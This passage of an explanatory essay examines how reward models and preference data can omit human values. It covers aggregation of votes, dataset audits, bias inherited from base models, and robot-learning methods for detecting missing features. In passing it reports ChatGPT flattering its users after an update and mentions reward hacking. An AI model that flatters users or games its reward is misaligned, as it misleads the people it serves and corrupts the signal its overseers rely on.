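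However, the reply depends on ratings reflecting what people already wanted. Shi and colleagues asked participants to choose between a human and an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose an AI in future, whether or not they had chosen one at first. In a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily. Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

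Users' approval of an AI may rise partly because they find by trying it that it is more helpful than they expected. It may also rise out of habit, or because they become more reluctant to deal with the difficulty of talking to other people. A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these has happened. If the system helps form the preferences it is later rewarded for satisfying, then satisfying them is weak evidence that it has served its users well.

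"What users want" can mean what they click on or what they say they want. On Twitter, the two differed for political tweets, so a survey could reveal the fault in the engagement ranking. For flattery, a survey would probably mislead in the same direction as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the flattering answers as better. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the conversation. They could ask users weeks later whether the advice had helped, or test directly how well an assistant supports people's agency.

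Surveying Tom later would give him time to regret taking the assistant's version of the story to work. The delay would not help if he still believed that version, and the survey would leave out Leila unless someone asked her too.

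## Which values learned reward models and written principles carry

The care-home managers never thought to reward consultation, and Tom's thumbs-up does not reflect what he did to Leila. To capture such concerns, developers can train a reward model on comparisons made by many people, or write the concerns down for an AI grader to apply. Both methods capture much that a formula would leave out, but neither captures everything people care about.

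### What a vote leaves out

Suppose a chatbot can answer a beginner's question either curtly or gently. Three-quarters of people slightly prefer the curt answer, which they value 1 point more than the gentle one. The other quarter feel humiliated by the curt answer and lose 10 points. If a developer asks a large sample to choose, and everyone picks the answer that is better for them, 75% pick the curt one.

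The developer then fits a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. Let d be the curt answer's score minus the gentle answer's score. The model puts the chance of a curt choice at 1/(1 + e^−d), and training looks for the d that makes the recorded choices most probable. That means minimizing:

loss = −0.75 × ln(1/(1 + e^−d)) − 0.25 × ln(1/(1 + e^d))

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the observed share, so 1/(1 + e^−d) = 0.75 and d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. The reward therefore favours the curt answer. But giving everyone that answer changes average welfare by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75 points. The fit does not use the 10, so d would still be 1.10 if that number were 2 or 1,000.

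Real people choose less consistently, so their choices reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who gains 1 point from the curt answer picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who loses 10 almost never does. The curt answer's share falls to 55% and d falls to 0.19, which still has the wrong sign. A loss of 100 would hardly change this, because people who lose 10 already reject the curt answer nearly every time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that if each user provides a single comparison, no training method can guarantee the best average outcome for users who differ, even if their choices follow the formula exactly.

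Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute the problem to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and the hidden context is who is choosing. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

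They also show that when there are more than two answers, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of people who would choose it over an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

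Without green as an option, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. A developer's choice of answers to compare can therefore change which of two answers scores higher, even if nobody changes their mind. In this example, the minority avoids the colour they like least under the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the rule's tendency to smooth over sharp disagreement may be one reason some models seem like a "safe average". The rule does not protect the people humiliated by curt answers, because the majority decides when only two answers are on offer.

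One remedy is to ask people how much better one answer is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary regression on people's utilities would recover the average, which is −1.75 in the chatbot example. But people would have to report their utilities on a common scale, and anyone with strong views would have a reason to exaggerate. People can also sometimes shift the scores learned from pairwise choices in their favour by misreporting what they prefer.

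Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria. Penalizing answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers obtained by tricking a chatbot. A developer could apply the same penalty to avoid curt answers. But because the method still learns from choices, it can detect that people disagree without showing that a quarter of them lose 10 points.

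In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust the language model to fit people's choices without first training a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same problem as methods that use a reward model, because it contains no theory of whose preferences should count.

### Counting the values in preference data

A value can also be missing because the data rarely touch on it. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values and sorted what they found into seven groups. Five researchers then assigned each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF to one group. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 texts was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The team trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. When people checked 500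 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

| Share of texts | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | OpenAI WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Justice and rights, the group of values that includes treating people with dignity, was the rarest in every dataset. It made up 0.04% of the WebGPT data, or about eight of 19,578 texts. Obi and colleagues argue that so few examples cannot cover the many forms justice takes, and they worry most about models for medicine or law enforcement.

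However, the shares for chosen and rejected texts are almost the same. If raters had consistently rewarded respect for rights, we might expect the chosen texts to show more of it. The labels seem to record what a conversation is about rather than how well the reply handles it. In one text that Obi and colleagues describe from the civility and tolerance group, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply goes along with the request and jokes about redefining the word "woman". The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each text, so in a longer conversation it may never have reached the reply that raters were judging.

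The audit could also miss a value in the opposite way. A reply about where to get a flu vaccination can be considerate or insulting, but the audit classifies the text as information seeking either way. If people learn about respect mostly from the tone of ordinary answers, the data may contain more of it than the audit's figure of 1.76%.

### What raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, breaks this difference down into features, with about four of a possible 32 active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, based on five pairs where the feature is strong, and a second model checks the description against other pairs. The researchers then estimate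 how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found, with the change in win rate for each in percentage points.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
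| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The first two rows conflict, though developers often mix such datasets when they train a model. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, they tended to vote for the answer that complied with a toxic request. The preference for optimism resembles the preference for flattery in approval ratings.

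The last row shows how a reward model can learn to penalize something that people care about. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that indifference to the environment explains the result. They read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. But a reward model trained on these choices might give a low score to an answer about sustainability even when the user needs one.

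Once developers find such a fault, they may be able to fix it by relabeling a small amount of data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where an unsafe answer had most clearly beaten a refusal, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and it did no worse on other subjects. The researchers had to decide that the raters were wrong, because nothing in the votes distinguishes a bad preference from a good one.

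Their method also reveals disagreement that an average would hide. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer can give each user the formatting they like, but doing the same with political views is riskier because it could trap people in echo chambers.

The most important limit on preference data is that people can only choose between the answers in front of them. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, raters cannot express a preference between secular and traditional values. The PRISM dataset took its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed in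 content. Suppose a care-home manager asks a chatbot how to announce a new roster, and both answers tell her to pin it to the notice board. Her choice between them contains no information about whether staff should be consulted, and having more raters compare the same two answers would not add any.

This audit also misses some of what reward models learn from the choices. Its features account for only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. With only 32 features per dataset, a concern that arises in one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature.

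### What comes from the base model

A reward model can respond to values that its preference data never touched, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (2026), by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, examines how much that underlying language model matters. The researchers had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 variants of questions such as what the greatest or worst thing ever is. The words came from lists that psychologists use to study values.

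Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about communion, such as "friends", with differences of medium size. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama model gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma model to "Love".

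To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make the gap small. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both others after that many comparisons.

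So when preference data contain nothing about a value, the base model may still bring that value into the reward, much as law and custom add terms to the human mover's contract. In questions about the greatest thing ever, for instance, Llama models ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma models did, and words about care lower. A developer who chose a base model for its speed or price would also be choosing between values, probably without knowing it.

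One-word answers are a crude test, however. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, whether the question was about the greatest thing ever or the worst. That pattern cannot reflect approval of authority, and may only show that some words score well whatever the question. The difference for fairness was not significant when the question was about the worst thing. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers a few words long, but a high score for "Freedom" does not show that a model would favour advice that lets a nurse turn down a shift.

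### Race, gender and benchmark scores

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a good score also means good social judgment. They tested 27 models, including ordinary reward models and language models trained by DPO, which can also score answers. Their main test for stereotypes starts with a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and compares the scores of two continuations, one in which he came to the country illegally and one in which he is a legal citizen.

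The table shows the rank correlation between the benchmark score and each result for the 24 models that had one. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with higher benchmark scores always did better.

| | All 24 models | 13 ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions about safety and morality | 0.80* | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56* | 0.74* |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52* | 0.70* |
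| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

*Statistically significant.

The negative figure for gender could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It also comes from mixing two types of model, since DPO models were close to neutral on gender whatever their benchmark score. It is safer to conclude that the benchmark contains no useful information about gender stereotypes. The positive figure for race reflects differences between families of base models and disappears among models of the same family, so raising a model's benchmark score would not necessarily make it less prone to racial stereotypes. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that values come partly from the base model.

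Overall scores can hide these differences. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, looks almost neutral across all the stereotype pairs, but it scored the stereotype higher in 64% of the pairs about gender and the opposite continuation higher in 57% of the pairs about race. Of the 16 ordinary reward models in the full set, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

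Two tests of the same value can also disagree. Another reward model, ArmoRM-8B, had the strongest leaning toward gender stereotypes on the first test among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely, scoring the stereotype higher in 67% of pairs. But it was almost perfectly balanced on a second test, which swaps "he" and "she" in sentences about people in various occupations. A developer who ran only the second test would have missed this leaning. A model that passed both tests could still be unfair in other ways, since fairness has several meanings that cannot all hold at once.

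Some models avoided stereotypes by preferring irrelevant sentences. InternLM2-7B, which had the strongest tendency to avoid stereotypes of the five, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. A developer who used it to pick the best of several answers might get inoffensive but irrelevant ones.

### How the format of the test changes the result

Most of these tests presented text to the reward model without an instruction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated several of them with one, such as a request to describe a morally acceptable action, and some results changed completely.

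| Model | How often it scored this text higher | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | The morally acceptable action | 39% | nearly 100% |
| INF-ORM-70B | The more pleasant situation | 42% | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B | The relevant but stereotypical sentence over an irrelevant one | 44% | 87% |
| InternLM2-7B | The stereotype over its opposite | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-8B | "He" over "she" | 73% | 61% |

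Without an instruction, INF-ORM-70B seemed to do worse than chance at recognizing right and wrong, although it had the highest benchmark score of all. Adding the instruction showed that it could tell them apart. InternLM2-7B had seemed to be the only one of the five models that avoided stereotypes overall, though it did worse on relevance, but with the instruction it behaved much like the other four.

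Scoring the same texts in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of the decisions about "he" and "she", so small gaps on that test are just noise. The broad pattern for race, gender and occupation held when the wording changed. An auditor who wants to know how a reward model will behave in training should still test it on text in the form used in training, and try more than one wording.

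A more basic limit of these audits is that none of them would detect a value missing from the taxonomy, datasets and answers they rely on. Obi and colleagues could count only the seven groups in their taxonomy, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez could test only values for which someone had already built a dataset. Movva and colleagues don't need a list of values, but their method depends on differences between the answers that people happened to compare.

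### What naming a value achieves

Reward models already respond to a good deal of ordinary morality. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave their five models short stories in which someone either follows a social norm or breaks it, such as buying a new toothbrush instead of using a partner's. The models scored the decent action higher in 88–95% of cases, although nobody had told them the norm. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports an internal feature in a reward model that becomes active for text about privacy, respect and responsible communication, and that goes with answers people prefer. (The description of the feature comes from GPT-4o, so it is only as reliable as that model's reading of the examples.)

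The experiment with instructions shows that naming what is wanted can bring out such knowledge. All five models recognized the acceptable action in at least 96% of the standard short pairs once the instruction asked for it. The same instruction made little difference with long Reddit posts about real conflicts. Given one post about acceptable conduct and one about unacceptable conduct, the models scored the acceptable one higher only 58–66% of the time. Naming a value therefore seems to work best where it is obvious how the value applies, and Ruth's dismissal looks more like one of the Reddit posts than like the toothbrush story.

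The principles that AI companies publish are mostly broad. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names fairness and people's autonomy among many considerations for the model to weigh, without giving them fixed weights. Dignity is more like a constraint, at least in one respect, because Claude should treat users with basic dignity even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise.

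If a developer uses principles like these for training, an AI grader has to turn them into numbers. One way is to show the grader two answers, ask which fits the principles better, and fit a reward model to its choices, as with other preference data. Suppose the grader picks the gentle answer over the curt one nine times out of ten because a principle mentions respect. The reward model then scores the gentle answer higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. That corrects the majority's vote, but the gap still depends on how often the grader preferred the gentle answer, not on how badly the curt one hurts people.

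A rubric can record the size of the difference. Suppose it scores brevity and respect from 0 to 10. The curt answer gets 9 for brevity and 2 for respect, and the gentle one gets 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for respect, the curt answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gentle answer wins by 7.2 to 6.2. As with the care home's penalty for short rests, someone has to choose the weights.

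The grader also interprets the word "respect" in each case. It could easily equate respect with polite wording and give high marks to a warm dismissal letter that ignored Ruth's account. A developer can reduce this error with more specific criteria, such as whether the letter responds to the employee's account, but each criterion then covers fewer situations.

Evidence from deployed systems is mixed at best. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. ArmoRM-8B, which leaned toward gender stereotypes, predicts 19 named qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and combines them into a score using weights that depend on the request. Neither case isolates the effect of the written principles or named qualities. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on sets of principles that differ by only one,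 and compare them where that principle conflicts with what users approve of.

Researchers can also infer principles from people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* searches for the short list of principles that would best enable a language model to reproduce a set of recorded preferences. The principles are easy to read, and the researchers used them to detect biases in human feedback. But Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences with their own method, including the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers, which the inverse method missed.

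A company could compare the extracted list with the one it meant to train on. If its constitution includes autonomy and the list extracted from its preference data does not, the two sources of reward probably disagree, or the answers in the data never differed in how much they left for the user to decide. The comparison would not reveal a concern missing from both lists, as consultation would be if the care home's written principles omit it and no pair of answers differed on it.

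## Detecting a missing value from people's choices

Auditors can miss consultation if the care home's written principles omit it and no two answers in the preference data differ on it. But people often act on values they have never put into words. Suppose a manager keeps rejecting the scheduler's best-scoring roster for one that scores worse. If no weighting of hours, wages, rests and resignations can explain her choices, the formula is probably missing something she cares about. Robotics researchers have turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on people teaching a robot arm.

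### Choices that no weighting explains

The test relies on a standard model of imperfect choice. Let R be an option's reward, a weighted sum of its features. The model makes the probability of picking an option proportional to exp(βR):

P(option i) = e^(βR_i) / Σ_j e^(βR_j)

The sum is over all the available options. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β ≥ 0 describes how closely the person's choices follow the reward. When β is 0, her choices don't depend on the reward, and when β is very large, she nearly always chooses the option with the highest reward. Researchers often fix β in advance. If they estimate it instead, they can use it to judge how far to trust the list of features. A low estimate for every possible set of weights suggests that the listed features don't account for the person's choices.

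Suppose the scheduler's only feature is hours filled per dollar. Each week for three weeks, it offers a manager three shift plans that score 2, 1 and 0, and she picks each plan once. The table shows the probability the model assigns to her picks. The last column adds a second feature, "staff were consulted", worth 3 points, and assumes that staff had discussed one plan each week and that she always picked that one.

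| Score of the plan she picked | β = 2 | β = 0 | β = 2, consultation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.333 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| All three picks | 0.0016 | 0.037 | 0.85 |

With the original feature, the likelihood of all three picks is 0.0016 at β = 2 and 0.037 at β = 0, about 23 times higher. Assuming that she dislikes efficiency doesn't change the likelihood at β = 2, because reversing the feature's sign swaps the probabilities 0.867 and 0.016 and leaves 0.117 as it was. The best estimate of β is 0, because her picks score 1 on average, as random picks would. Once the model includes consultation, it predicts her picks.

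Three picks are very little data, however, and random choice could produce the same pattern. A manager who chose at random would pick each plan once 22% of the time. The probability of these exact picks is 0.037 for that manager and 0.029 for one who loosely followed efficiency, with β = 0.5, so the two are hard to distinguish. The explanation could also fit the picks by coincidence. If someone marked one plan a week at random, the marks would match all three picks one time in 27, so an analyst who tried 27 irrelevant features of this kind could expect about one to fit.

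### Corrections to a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed the test for robots that learn when people push them. Existing methods treated each push as evidence about which weights were right, without considering that all the weights might be wrong. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the only feature in the robot's objective is the arm's height above the table. If the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot may learn to stay low.

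*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The program considered 19 sets of weights on these features, each combined with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Doubling every weight and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers scaled every set to the same length to make the values of β comparable.

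| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the program inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high β for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting point | No | For some people, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

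In the third row, a known feature hid a missing one. Moving the cup away from the body also moved it away from the laptop, so the program found an explanation that fitted well but was wrong. In the care home, plans that staff have discussed may also contain fewer short rests. The scheduler might then attribute the manager's choices to rest and give no sign that anything was missing. In the fourth row, people lowered the cup gradually, but the formula rated dropping it to table height at once as best, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

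Pushes need a faster calculation because the robot has to respond immediately. The program compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight the model gives to her effort. If she pushes with a strength of 5 where 4 would have been enough, the difference between the squares is 9. If she pushes with a strength of 10, the difference is 84, and the estimate of β is about one-ninth as large. The extra effort suggests she was trying to change something else.

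Another 12 people each corrected a feature that the researchers named. The estimate of β was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). In a further study, the robot learned as people corrected it. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought it significantly closer to the intended behaviour than keeping β fixed (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding the task. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same two experiments on pushes, so the later paper does not replicate them.

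The robot improved mainly by learning less from pushes that its features could not explain. This protected what it had already learned, but a care-home scheduler that did the same would discard the corrections that point to consultation as a missing value. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every set of weights, which would be a better way to use the signal to find omitted values.

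Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can also mean the choice model is wrong, for instance because people do not choose as the formula assumes. A high β becomes less reassuring as the list of features grows, because some combination of them will fit almost any single choice. This is a serious limit for modern reward models, which are large networks that can represent very many patterns. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data, so that no single wrong explanation fits all of it.

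### Teaching the missing feature

A low β indicates that something is missing but not what it is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), when β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature through "feature traces". To give one, the person places the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature no longer matters.

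The feature should be stronger at every earlier position in a trace than at every later one, so each trace provides many comparisons. A trace with 39 positions, the average in one of the experiments, gives 741. A small neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero, then sets the weight using the earlier correction it could not explain.

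The researchers first taught the robot six features themselves. One of them kept the arm further from a person when it was in front of her than when it was at her side. This feature comes closest to a social norm, but the network still learned it from positions in space.

The researchers then asked 12 people, all with technical backgrounds and 11 of them men, to teach three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The features they taught were far more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than rewards that a network learned from experts' demonstrations of the whole task.

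The researchers told participants which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and that something as abstract as comfort may be too hard to demonstrate. A care-home manager might be able to rank ten past rosters by how much say staff had in them. But the network can build a feature only from the data it receives. If the home's records contain only names, hours and wages, the network may find no pattern, and someone would first have to start recording how each roster was decided.

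### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's choice of reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to pick a reward that leads to good behaviour in the setting where they develop the system, so the choice is weak evidence of what they want in situations that never arose there. The method infers a range of possible true rewards from the chosen one, and the system plans cautiously where these differ.

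The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on a 2017 machine-learning conference, describes a robot that first encounters lava after training. Because there was no lava in training, a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour during training as one that ignores it. The robot cannot tell which reward the designer intended, so it goes around the lava.

Suppose the designers developed the care-home scheduler in a home that discussed every roster at a weekly meeting. Another home then installs it, and there it can also post rosters without a meeting. The original reward gives no evidence about whether skipping the meeting matters, so the method might treat weights of −3, 0 and +3 on skipping it as equally likely. On the known features, the best roster with a meeting scores 10 and the best one without scores 10.5. The unknown weight averages zero, so a system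 that maximizes the expected score still skips the meeting. A system that plans for the worst case gives the roster without a meeting a score of 7.5, so it keeps the meeting. Uncertainty about the weight therefore protects the meeting only if the system is also cautious.

Inverse reward design could therefore prompt the scheduler to ask about a roster posted without a meeting, which its ordinary reward would not lead it to do. The method in *Inverse Reward Design* is meant to detect unfamiliar situations even when the system receives many raw measurements instead of labelled features. The paper's experiments suggest that it can reduce both side effects and reward hacking.

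However, the method detects new features, which may not be valuable ones. The scheduler would be just as cautious about a harmless change, such as a new roster format. And if the original home had discussed some rosters and not others, the method would wrongly infer that the designers were indifferent to consultation, because it assumes that designers who cared about it would have chosen a reward that led to it. The managers in this example had not thought of it.

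In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer answers further questions by choosing between rewards. The true reward can come from a wider set than the options she is shown, and that set might include a penalty she never wrote. But someone has to define the set and estimate how likely each reward in it is to be the true one. If no reward in the set depends on consultation, more questions will not reveal whether consultation matters.

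### Features that people neglect when they teach

People may also know that something matters but fail to show it. Someone who is teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find features that the demonstrations have not taught properly. They give each feature its own β:

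P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is the amount of feature i in the demonstration, w_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product β_i w_i affects the probability. If she ignores the laptop because she doesn't mind where the cup goes, w_i is 0. If she cares but is busy with the cup, β_i is close to 0. Her demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot has to ask her which one applies.

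To decide what to ask about, the program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in demonstrations from simulated people, some of whom attend to the feature while others ignore it. It then names the features that people have probably neglected, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations. In simulations that started with ten demonstrations, adding up to five targeted ones generally improved the learned reward faster than adding demonstrations requested for randomly chosen features.

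The program can ask only about features on a list that someone has supplied. The number of possible sets of neglected features doubles with each added feature, from 16 sets for four features to more than a million for 20, so the list has to be short. Merker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove irrelevant features such as the distance to an apple.

A language model might also help to write the list, and could plausibly suggest consultation to the care-home managers, but the wording of the filter affects which suggestions are kept. In the robot experiments, the model was told to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop it if its effect was unclear. That rule is sensible for a task involving apples, but it could easily exclude a concern whose harm is subtle or disputed.

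The study with people tested whether a targeted request helps. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the program can find that feature itself. They also told participants all four goals of the task in advance.

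Merker and colleagues measured how well the learned reward picked out good movements, as a share of the range between the worst and the best. This score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour. However, when the robot had named a feature, the program also weighted the new demonstrations on the assumption that people had attended to that feature. Once Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without this weighting, the reward got worse even when the robot had named the feature.

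So most of the measured gain seems to come from knowing what people were attending to rather than from better demonstrations. That knowledge is still useful, and a robot that has not named a feature cannot safely assume that people are attending to it. Participants also reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem. This suggests that staff may not notice an omitted value just by looking at a finished roster.

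### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Demonstrations are tiring, and people may struggle again with a feature they found hard to show the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot generates two movements and asks which one the person prefers. It starts with confident estimates of how much the well-taught features matter and no firm estimates for the neglected ones, and it assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. It then picks the pair of movements for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, usually a pair that differs on a neglected feature.

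Hypothetical options let people reject bad behaviour without anyone having to suffer it. Merker and colleagues showed the movements in simulation because running arbitrary movements on a real robot arm would have been dangerous. A safety filter would have left only acceptable movements to compare, and they cite evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject. A care-home manager could likewise compare two imaginary rosters with the same hours, wages and rests, one agreed with staff and the other posted without warning. Her choice would show whether she prefers to involve staff, which she could not show by choosing between two rosters that were both posted without warning.

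In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. The researchers then asked 12 people to answer ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the new starting beliefs and with and without an explanation of what to focus on. The new starting beliefs and the explanations both significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But participants did not significantly prefer any condition, and the explanations did not make them feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn.

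The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, as in the earlier study. In simulation, mistakes in the program's own list sometimes gave the robot a worse starting point, because it discarded what people had already taught it well.

In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations that focused people on it helped at first, but the reward then got worse as the questions continued. People were judging that feature alone, so their answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature. Similarly, a manager who says she prefers consultation, all else equal, has not said how many staffed hours she would give up for it.

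### When choices are not enough

All these methods need the value to affect somebody's choices. If every roster on offer was drawn up without consultation, no choice between them can favour it. It also matters whose choices the system observes. A manager who has never consulted anyone may choose rosters exactly as the formula predicts. Her staff don't choose the rosters, so they would have to object in some other way, perhaps by refusing extra shifts. The system would need data on those refusals, and staff who fear for their jobs may not refuse at all.

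Combining different people's choices can also produce a low estimate of β when no feature is missing. Suppose one nurse picks early shifts over late ones 88% of the time and another picks late shifts just as often. Each follows a clear preference, with β = 2, but together they choose early shifts half the time, so the estimate of β is 0. Estimating each nurse's weights separately would solve this but would need more data from each nurse. People may also choose inconsistently between options they cannot rank, as with the preferential gaps Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

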